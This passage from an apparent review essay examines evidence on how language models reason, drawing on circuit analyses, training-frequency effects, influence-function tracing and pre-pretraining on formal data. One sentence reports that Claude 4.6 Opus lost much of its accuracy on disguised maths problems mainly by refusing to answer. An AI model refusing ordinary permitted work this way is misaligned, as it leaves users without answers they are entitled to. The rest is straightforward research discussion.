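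Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The circuit was working before the models became accurate, and the contribution of individual heads increased as much as eightfold between one example and ten. Copying activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate which pattern to follow, so the copied activity must have supplied the rule. A low score can therefore mean that a model has a symbolic mechanism but hasn't activated it strongly enough.

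### The same logic in different topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, looked for abstract structure in longer arguments. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical structures with 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This produced 2,430 arguments, many with the same logic but hardly any words in common.

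Zhou and colleagues gave the arguments to Qwen and Llama models and averaged the activity in the last layer over the tokens of each step. Each argument then becomes a path through the points y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, where yₜ is the average for step t. They compared the paths by the positions of the points, by the changes between them (yₜ − yₜ₋₁, which they call velocity), and by curvature. The curvature at three successive points is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that passes through them, so it is high where the path bends sharply.

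These are the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Language had by far the largest effect on position. For velocity and curvature, arguments with the same logic were more alike than those with the same topic or language. The other five models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls how a model's representation moves from step to step, and that learning to predict text can be enough to produce this structure.

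That conclusion may be too strong for these similarities, because rewriting an argument on another topic preserves more than its logic. If the third step is a long "if" sentence in the original, it probably is in every version, and sentences of the same type and length might shift a model's activity in similar ways. Shuffling the steps doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the match between sentence types as well as between logical steps. A better control would keep the sentence types in order but change the logic, for example by swapping terms so that the conclusion no longer follows.

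The models also only read these arguments and didn't have to draw conclusions. Zhou and colleagues say they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. The main experiments involved no interventions, so these regular paths might be a by-product of reading that a model doesn't use when it reasons.

### Structure that a network may not use

The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the other studies. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, so a good fit to a network's vectors doesn't prove that the network works symbolically.

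McCoy and colleagues have a good answer to the simplest form of this objection, which is that their formula often failed. In the experiments with letters, they tried defining each letter's role by its two neighbours. This gave the formula 729 roles to adjust, compared with 21 for positions from both ends, but it worked less well. The formula is also restrictive. With positions from the left as roles, the vectors for four lists have to satisfy

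E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z),

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. An arbitrary network has no reason to obey this equation. The edits are better evidence still, since they changed the model's answers in the way the formula predicted.

However, success with one set of roles doesn't show that the network uses exactly those roles. A network that counted positions only from the left would also pass a test with positions from both ends, because those roles include all the information it uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and say they aimed to test for symbolic structure in general rather than to identify a particular version of it. Other proposed ways of storing symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, so the results don't distinguish between these methods.

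A further limitation is that the researchers chose the roles in advance, for problems that follow strict templates. Every arithmetic problem had one of two forms, and a simple grammar generated every sentence. Ordinary prose has no predefined list of roles, and the structure that GPT-OSS uses for a templated sentence may not hold for a long news article. An earlier version of DISCOVER could find roles without being given them, which might help extend the method to ordinary text.

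The labels in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* also depend on the researchers' choices. Whether a head counts as content-sensitive depends on which words they swapped and how much each swap changed the answer. To save computation, Studdiford and Lupyan measured only what each head adds directly to the model's output. A head that detects a relation early and passes it on to later heads, as symbol abstraction heads do, could therefore get a low score for structure. The researchers report that their estimates closely matched the real effects of disabling heads, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

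### How both conclusions could be right

The findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. A structure of roles and fillers always includes content. If a painting is north of Ali, a model could represent "painting" and "Ali" in the right roles and still choose the wrong answer because of what it has learned about paintings. Assigning words to roles records the stated relation but doesn't determine what follows from it. The semantic account could then be right about how the model infers, even if the model represents the problem symbolically.

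Content could also influence answers because the symbols are imperfect. McCoy and colleagues think that networks come close to being symbolic systems but never fully become them. In one test on complex sentences, a separate network recovered the full sentence 71% of the time from GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% of the time from the formula's versions of them. The formula seems to have removed noise from an existing structure. Yang and colleagues found that their symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads retained some information about the particular tokens, and suggest that this could explain content effects. If the variable B always retains some information about the word it stands for, later steps can respond to that word.

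The type of problem probably matters too. The six GPT-OSS tasks have exact answers that follow from the prompt, while the everyday problems also require knowledge about stoves, tables and stews. The experiments on ordering showed that the same network can use different methods for familiar and unfamiliar material.

Li and Webb's experiments suggest why training might lead to this division. In networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, exchanging roles A and B switched the answer in 5% of trials after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. They also found signs of symbolic mechanisms in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network with no attention heads. They conclude that the main cause is the diversity of the training data, not the network's design.

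Text about arithmetic is diverse in this sense because almost any number can appear in any position in a sum, but "north of" usually describes cities, countries and landmarks, and rarely paintings. A model could learn to treat numbers as interchangeable while its grasp of compass directions remained tied to the kinds of places it had read about. This explanation would account for both sets of results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

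Researchers could test this by making DISCOVER's edits on the everyday problems, replacing "painting" with "Chicago" inside the model while leaving the role unchanged. If the model then answered as it does when the prompt mentions Chicago, this would show that the content effect comes from the filler in an otherwise symbolic structure. They could also disable the heads that Yang and colleagues identified and measure accuracy on the same problems. A large drop would mean that models need abstract variables even for problems where their errors look like pattern matching.

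## Tracing answers back to training documents

The memory account is mainly a claim about where a model's abilities came from, and experiments on a network's activity reveal little about this. If the account is right, a model's accuracy on a question should depend on how often similar material appeared in its training text.

### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with public training text. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Its average accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between problems with 24 and problems with 23, although a general method of multiplication would work equally well for both.

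The size of the effect is the gap between accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers and accuracy on the rarest tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

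These results fit the memory account, but frequency is hard to separate from difficulty. Numbers such as 2 and 10 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Frequent examples could also strengthen a rule or procedure, so a frequency effect doesn't show that the model retrieved its answers.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted a related effect, that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks with only one right answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 still showed this effect. Its accuracy at decoding a simple letter-shifting cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But o1 is very unlikely to have retrieved the improbable messages it decoded correctly, so the effect looks more like interference with a method the model had learned.

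### Familiar problems with changes

Researchers have also altered well-known problems to see whether models still solve them. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models did worse on the new versions, called GSM-Symbolic, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models' logical reasoning is limited.

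Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after the researchers controlled for this, the change remained significant in only four. For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The 12 models without a significant change may still have been affected, since there were only 100 original problems to compare with.

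*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every newer model it tested also did worse on GSM-Symbolic, but the larger numbers could have contributed to those drops.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided that problem by changing only the text. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing two problems together. Most prompts explained how to undo the disguise. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. It also fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused to answer.

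GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore depended little on the usual wording. They could still have relied on memory, because a model that has undone the disguise could recognise a published problem and recall its answer.

Making a problem impossible is a better test for this purpose. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) inserted contradictions into 177 olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had solved twice. The prompt allowed the model to decline. The model detected the contradiction in 23% of attempts on the one-fifth of problems whose text was most familiar to it, and in 39% on the least familiar fifth. It also reached its token limit more often on the most familiar problems (40% of attempts, compared with 24%). If all the attempts that reached the limit were counted as misses, excluding them would raise the detection rates to about 38% and 51%, so the limit probably explains only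 part of the difference. The memory account predicts the remaining difference if familiar text leads a model to repeat the original solution.

### Influence functions

Errors on rare or altered problems are indirect evidence of what a model learned from. A more direct method would be to remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether a given answer became less probable. Repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation. An influence function instead estimates, from the finished model, how the probability of an answer would change if one document's weight in training changed slightly.

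Let L(x, θ) be the loss on document x of a model with parameters θ. If x gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises

(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ).

The gradient of this expression is zero at the minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε shows that the best parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ). Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. If f(θ) is the logarithm of the answer's probability, then

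influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

The score is positive when parameter changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer more probable. H reduces the score where the rest of the training data strongly constrain the parameters.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and increasing it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 0.4 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.5. If H = 2, the influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1. If the loss curved twice as sharply, so that H = 4, the document's influence would be 0.05.

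The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the method to grammar, therefore treats a score as a measure of how the model responds to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence. H is also far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it.

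### Ruis and colleagues' experiment

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare reasoning with factual recall. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, from throughout the models' pretraining.

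Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. In 20 of the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. In the other 20, the 7B model did two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of problem on which the models scored at least 80%. They calculated each document's influence on the whole written answer, including the steps, and divided it by the amount of information in that answer to compare long and short answers.

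If a model retrieved its answers, each question should have its own set of influential documents. That was largely true of the factual questions. The documents' influence scores for any two of them had an average correlation of only 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model. Reasoning questions of the same type shared more of their influential documents. One page of exercises on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

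Similar wording could have caused this, so Ruis and colleagues added control questions that were worded like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For each type of reasoning question, they then counted the pairs whose correlation was higher than any between that type and a question that needed no reasoning.

| Questions | Pairs above that level | Highest correlation |
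| --- | --- | --- |
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step sums, 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations for linear equations mostly reflect superficial similarities. The layout of the answers also affected the correlations for the other types of problem, which were usually highest when both the method and the layout matched.

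Another reason for caution is that the formula gives two answers correlated scores whenever their gradients are similar. The correlations are good evidence that a model handles different numbers in a similar way, but weaker evidence about which documents taught it to do so, since a model that had learned a general rule would also produce them.

### Answers and methods in the top documents

In a more direct test, Ruis and colleagues looked for each answer in the 500 documents that most influenced it (the top 0.01% of the sample). They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. Both times, the answer was spread across separate documents, each containing the result of one step.

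This contrast is partly due to the sample containing few complete answers to the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues therefore also searched a random subset of the documents for the results of individual reasoning steps. For the 7B model, 9 of the 43 documents containing such a result were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 documents containing a factual answer. For the 35B model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. Documents with factual answers were still more often in the top 0.02%, but the difference was much smaller than in the headline figures.

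Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that divided the difference in y by the difference in x.

The results for linear equations were less clear. Ruis and colleagues had a larger model label how each influential document related to the question. The model most often labeled documents as containing linear equations without solving them. It used this label more than five times as often as the one for mathematics that solved such an equation.

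Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. This suggests that the models drew on many documents for their methods. For the 35B model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, which Ruis and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but note that noise could explain the result.

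### The role of code

Developers widely believe that training on code helps models reason, and the influence scores give this some support. For the 7B model, pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for each reasoning question as in the training data. For the 35B model, they were 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common as expected over much of the ranking.

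But code was equally prominent among the documents that made the reasoning answers less probable. It was also overrepresented for the control questions, which needed no reasoning. So code affects how these models answer mathematical questions, but the scores don't show that it improves their reasoning overall. The models might learn useful procedures from some code, while other code might make a different format or notation more likely.

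### What the documents say about the four accounts

The slope results favour the procedure account over the memory account. The influential documents showed the method with other numbers or with variables, and the same documents influenced answers to many different questions. The results for two-step sums also support the procedure account, but less strongly. Ruis and colleagues don't claim that models never retrieve solutions, and they accept that a model can memorise test questions that appear often enough in its training data.

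The semantic account remains largely untested, because these tasks depend little on relations between ordinary words. The documents about slopes also used "slope", "line" and "points" together, so the semantic account would also predict their influence. A better test would take a model's answers to problems about family relationships and check whether the most influential training documents were worked kinship puzzles, as the procedure account predicts, or biographies and novels that merely mentioned aunts, sisters and mothers.

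Tracing is also poor at distinguishing procedures from rules. A model trained on many examples of slope calculations could learn the procedure or form a general rule, and the same documents would be influential in either case.

### How far to trust the scores

The 2.5 billion tokens were a small fraction of the pretraining data, so the sample may have missed rare documents that the models relied on. If so, Ruis and colleagues ranked only the less important ones. They think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to depend on rare text for simple subtraction and multiplication.

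The calculation also covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated attention as fixed. Yang and colleagues found their symbolic mechanisms in attention heads, so the scores could be too low for documents that helped form such mechanisms. This makes the scores a particularly weak test of the rule account.

Ruis and colleagues also simplified the calculation by ignoring the fine-tuning data. The models that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned on examples of instructions and responses, but the researchers used the base models for the documents' part of the formula. If the models learned to set out their steps from the fine-tuning data, the analysis misses that data's contribution. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning, scoring worked solutions as a whole, by passage and by token.

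Ruis and colleagues checked that the scores could identify data that mattered. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which required arithmetic. Its accuracy was 57% when they retrained it without 2,000 randomly chosen examples, but 38% when they removed the 2,000 with the highest influence scores instead. This is good evidence that the method works for fine-tuning, but repeating the check for pretraining was not feasible.

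On the 36 questions that both models answered, the documents' scores for the 7B and 35B models had an average correlation of only 0.02. Even when both models gave exactly the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues think that larger models rely on different documents, but unreliable scores could also explain the low correlations.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining data where they knew which sentences mattered. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained reduced models without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, and checked whether influence functions found the removed sentences.

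For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

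A document can therefore matter without ranking near the top, which makes the absence of reasoning answers from Ruis and colleagues' top documents weaker evidence against retrieval. But this limitation doesn't easily explain why factual answers appeared in those documents far more often than reasoning answers, because facts were among the hardest things for the method to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models and didn't test any reasoning tasks.

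### How comparisons develop during training

Another approach is to test a model repeatedly during training and relate its answers to the text it has been trained on so far. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained transformers with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, plus varying amounts of artificial text comparing countries.

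At each stage of training, a regression predicted a model's choices from how often each country had appeared in the text, the order of the countries in the question, and their actual areas. When 0.1% of the training text consisted of comparisons, the models first chose the country that had appeared more often in the text, then favoured either the first or the last country in the question, and finally began to choose by area. With 0.01% or none, they never began to choose by area. With 1%, they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing by area.

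Frequency is a useful shortcut because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. To test whether uneven mentions caused the first, frequency-based phase, Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. That phase became much weaker, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is causal evidence, although selecting the text this way also changed its topics.

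The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The 1B and 7B models, named for their billions of parameters, never learned to compare countries by area. The 13B model began to do so after about a trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, such as the ages of universities and the earnings of films, asking for the larger item in one version and the smaller in another. After 9 billion tokens, frequency best predicted the model's choices in 15 of these 18 cases. The 15 included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent one usually gives the wrong answer. The early choices therefore reflected how often the model had seen the names more than any partial knowledge of the answers.

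A model can use this shortcut without having memorised any comparisons, so frequency effects don't necessarily support the memory account. Memorised comparisons don't explain the final phase, because when Chan and colleagues left 20% of the country pairs out of the artificial text, the small model's choices on those pairs eventually followed area about as closely as its choices on the others.

The final phase fits the semantic account fairly well. The model could have learned to represent countries in order of size and compared their positions, like the networks that learned a familiar order in Russin and colleagues' experiments. But the regression only shows that the model's choices followed area, and Chan and colleagues didn't look for such an order inside the model.

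They did find that even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was the one mentioned more often. A frequency effect in a finished model, like the one Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J, could therefore be partly left over from a shortcut the model learned early in training, before it learned a better method.

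## Training on formal data before training on language

Besides tracing a model's abilities to its training text, researchers can train a model first on data that isn't about anything, such as logical formulas or strings of brackets, and then on ordinary text. If the first stage makes the model better at inference, the meaning of text can't be the only source of its ability to reason. The strong version of the semantic account would then be hard to defend, and whether the middle version holds would depend on the size of the benefit.

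Researchers often call the initial training on formal data pre-pretraining. McCoy and colleagues found symbolic structure in a finished model, which could have extracted that structure from meaningful text, whereas a network trained only on formal data could not have. Pre-pretraining is convincing evidence that reasoning need not rest on meaning learned from text only if its benefit persists after training on text and appears in tests of inference. Few experiments so far meet both conditions.

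### Derivations as training data

The most direct version of the experiment uses logic itself. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 inference schemata, which are patterns of inference with letters in place of content. In one of the simplest, Q follows from P → Q and P. The collection has 49 schemata from propositional logic, which covers words like "and", "or" and "if", 77 from term logic, the logic of syllogisms, and 121 from first-order logic, which adds variables and expressions such as "for all x".

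A program built each derivation by backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion and working back to premises that would prove it. In one example the conclusion is Q ∨ P ("Q or P"). The program finds a schema whose conclusion has this form and replaces the goal with that schema's premises:

G → Q, F → P, and G ∨ F.

At least one of G and F is true, and each implies one of Q and P, so at least one of Q and P is true. The program can expand these premises in the same way, for instance by replacing G → Q with G → H and H → Q. It stops after at most ten expansions, and the formulas it hasn't expanded become the premises of the derivation.

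The model reads the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and learns to predict the next step. In this example it would have to predict G → Q first and then Q ∨ P. The proofs aren't efficient. One published example derives the same formula three times before reaching its goal, so the proofs are better examples of valid steps than of planning.

The program also made five variants of each derivation by consistently replacing its symbols with random ones. The letter P therefore has no lasting associations, unlike X42, which had the same neighbours throughout training in Prystawski and colleagues' experiment. Only the logical signs, such as → and ∨, keep their roles. An inferentialist would count those roles as a kind of meaning, but the signs don't refer to anything in the world.

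Before training the model on text, Cheng and colleagues replaced its embeddings (the vectors that represent individual symbols at the input) and its output layer, which is used to predict symbols. The new ones were random and covered a vocabulary of about 32,000 English tokens. Nothing tied to a particular symbol could carry over, so any benefit from the earlier training had to come from the transformer layers in between.

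### Results after 100 billion tokens of text

Cheng and colleagues compared four models with 254 million parameters each. Three of them each trained first on about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, formal languages of matched brackets, or simple algorithms such as sorting a list. The fourth skipped this stage. All four then trained on the same set of educational web pages, about 100 billion tokens in total.

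| First stage | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks | Perplexity on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 87.4% | 11.07 |
| Formal languages | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| None (text only) | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 11.09 |

The models had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). They also scored about the same on a standard test of English grammar, but the logic-first model did clearly better on the 17 tasks. It reached 80% on them with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the text-only model. That figure is imprecise because the text-only model finished below 80%, so if it ever reached that level, its score must have fallen afterwards.

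Most of the tasks are linguistic, such as copying a string, turning "child" into "children", and working out who "she" refers to in a short sentence. One of the few that require inference is to decide whether Joel arrived before Mina, given that Ravi arrived after Mina but before Joel. This task and a similar one have only six test items each.

Another task has a single item. If every task counts equally towards the mean, that one answer is worth almost 6 points, which is most of the gap between the logic-first model and the next best. The gain on word forms is better supported, because the logic-first model led by at least 5.5 points on two tasks with 344 items in total.

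Cheng and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from 130, keeping those on which at least one model with a formal first stage reached 80%. This left out tasks that were hard for all the models, and would also have left out any task on which only the text-only model reached 80%. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The results are decent evidence that practice with derivations helps a small model learn from text, but they provide little evidence about hard reasoning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test reasoning in natural language. A more relevant comparison would use syllogisms with made-up words and unbelievable conclusions to see whether the logic-first model has a smaller content effect. The first stage taught no English, so the model still needed text for all of these tasks.

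### Questions that require a chain of facts

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing inference. Its formal data simulated a stack, a memory that removes its newest item first. If a program adds A, adds B, removes one item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. The model read a long list of such operations and had to predict what remained.

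The researchers used models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. After the first stage, each model trained on several billion tokens of text and then on 20,000 questions from one of three benchmarks that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The stack stage raised the smaller model's score on one benchmark, MuSiQue, by 3.9 points of F1, a measure of how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller, and the larger model didn't improve on one of them.

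Scores rose on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare or merge separate facts. The models didn't get better at predicting text. In a further test, small networks read the links of a ten-item ring in random order and had to find the item up to four steps along, which requires something like Russin and colleagues' algebraic strategy. The stack-first networks learned the task almost perfectly, while text-only networks still made errors at four steps.

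A control experiment makes a general warm-up effect unlikely. Shinnick and colleagues applied the same operations to a queue, which removes the oldest item, so the example above leaves B and C. Queue data is as meaningless as stack data and looks nearly identical, yet models trained on it first did worse on the question benchmarks than models with no first stage. Stack training helped less in the middle of the text stage than before it, and gave no average gain after it.

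These results are hard to explain if a model can draw only on the meaning of words. They also don't fit a narrow version of the procedure account, because the stack data contains no worked questions. The model must have carried over something more general, perhaps a way of tracking a changing state. But Shinnick and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, and the gains on questions appeared only after training on thousands of English examples.

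### Which layers carry the benefit

An earlier study, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues' *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), used partial transfer to locate what a network had learned from formal data. The researchers trained tiny transformers on one formal task, then copied all the layers, only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers into a new network. They started the remaining parts from untrained values, then trained the whole network on a different task.

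In one such task, the network read 30 markers, each followed by a value, and had to recall the value for a given marker. A network that started from random weights got 11.3% right.

| First task | All layers copied | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a list | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
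| Nested brackets | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

For the first three tasks, the attention layers had learned something useful for recall, presumably how to find an earlier token, while the other parts had learned patterns that interfered with it. For nested brackets, neither kind of layer was enough alone. The researchers also combined attention layers trained on the duplicates task with feed-forward layers trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours. The combined network did better than a randomly initialised one at recall, sorting and two forms of addition, although one of the addition gains was small compared with the variation between runs.

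Formal training could also do harm. Training on copying lowered sorting accuracy from 82.7% to 19.9%. Accuracy at predicting simple English stories rose only from 40.2% to 41.6% at best. Randomly shuffling the learned weights within each layer removed most of the benefit for recall and addition, but less of it for sorting and stories, so some of the benefit came just from having weights of a suitable size. The study tested skills that resemble the formal tasks, and it ran most of its tests without training the networks on text first. It is therefore stronger evidence about where a mechanism is stored than about its role in a language model.

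### Sentence structure with the words removed

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) used formal data that is closer to language. The title refers to the linguist Noam Chomsky's hypothesis that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. To make the data, a program built sentence structures with subjects, verbs and objects, marked whether the subject was singular or plural, and moved some phrases to the front, as happens in English questions. It then deleted the words, leaving strings of brackets and grammatical labels.

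They trained a model with a billion parameters on these strings for 500 steps and on web text for another 25,000. They carried the model's parameters over and used the same set of tokens in both stages, so this transfer was less strict than Cheng and colleagues'. Their main measure was how soon the model predicted text as well as a text-only model did after 25,000 steps. In one run it took 15,755 steps, so the saving, including the first stage, was

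1 − (15,755 + 500) / 25,000 = 35%.

The saving averaged 29% over three runs. Strings of brackets that can overlap, as in ( [ ) ], gave the same average saving, while simple nested brackets and random tokens gave none. The structural training didn't improve final scores on English grammar (75.5%, compared with 75.8% for text only).

Mita and colleagues also trained models on text after randomly replacing its content words with others of the same grammatical type. Such text is normally harder to predict, but the difference was smaller after structural training than after training on overlapping brackets. This suggests that the structural model relied less on which words tend to occur together. Reversed text was also harder than normal text for the structural model to learn, whereas the bracket-trained model learned both about equally well. Formal data can therefore make a network favour one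 kind of structure over another. But all these tests measure prediction or grammar, and a model can recognise that a sentence is well formed without being able to infer what follows from it.

### A network trained without any language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) omitted the text stage. They trained their prior-fitted language model, which has about 300 million parameters, on 150 billion tokens from random programs. Each program has 8 to 32 connected nodes, and each node repeatedly updates its value based on the values of other nodes. At every step, eight of the nodes supply one binary digit each, and these digits form one byte, the unit in which computers store text.

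Every training sequence came from a new program, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing sequences. It had to infer each program's regularities from the beginning of the sequence to predict the rest. The researchers then transferred the complete network with its weights frozen, gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages as a prompt, and measured how well it predicted the next byte. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of a language, the network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending partly on how many bytes each script uses per character.

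This is impressive for a network that had never trained on a word, but good prediction doesn't require much understanding. On computer code, an ordinary compression program that keeps statistics on recurring strings needed 1.82 bits per byte, and the network needed 1.54. The network also had a million bytes of text to learn from, or about 200,000 English words, so it could have picked up which words go together as it read. The experiment shows that an ability to learn from context can come from data without meaning, but it doesn't show whether the network then learns meaning from text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that the network still predicts text less well than modern language models.

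They came closest to testing inference with a task that compared numbers. After 8,192 examples in the prompt, the network identified the larger of two three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy when one was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. Russin and colleagues expect this pattern from a geometric strategy, which Geerts and colleagues had already found that networks can use on newly stated facts. A rule that compared the digits from left to right should have been about equally accurate in both cases.

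### Doubts about the benefit

Researchers disagree about how much formal data helps. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on a small amount of formal data (0.1% to 0.3%) let models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predict ordinary text equally well with 55% as much of it. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained first on formal data never predicted text better than models that spent the same computation on text. This was true even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be repeated, and when a model with 881 million parameters was trained on 50 billion tokens.

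They also reproduced an earlier success with cellular automata, in which the first stage improved perplexity by 5.4%. When they changed the scale of the embeddings' random starting values, the text-only model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of formal training disappeared. When they added formal training without reducing the text, it still helped models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best starting values the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Mita and colleagues' text stage was about 0.8 billion tokens, so their saving might not have lasted either.

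The comparison with equal computation matters most to developers, but the starting values matter more for the question of where reasoning comes from. If better random starting values can produce the same benefit, the benefit doesn't come from machinery for inference. Cheng and colleagues trained all four models with the same settings, so their result could have this weakness. The stack experiments are less likely to have it. On the ring task, random weights of the same size as the trained ones gave only a small part of the benefit, although that check had no text stage in between.

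Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose their skill at the formal task as soon as training switched to text. A model might still keep a mechanism it learned from the task, and two results suggest that some effect of the formal training lasts. The stack-first models kept their advantage at every point tested during the text stage. After 100 billion tokens of text, Cheng and colleagues' logic-first model still matched the intact text-only model with a third of its own weights removed.

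The negative findings are mostly about predicting text, which didn't improve in the stack experiments either. Stern and colleagues also used broad benchmarks and saw few overall gains, but they accept that the averages could hide narrower abilities. They didn't test stacks or logical derivations.

### Formal data and the semantic account

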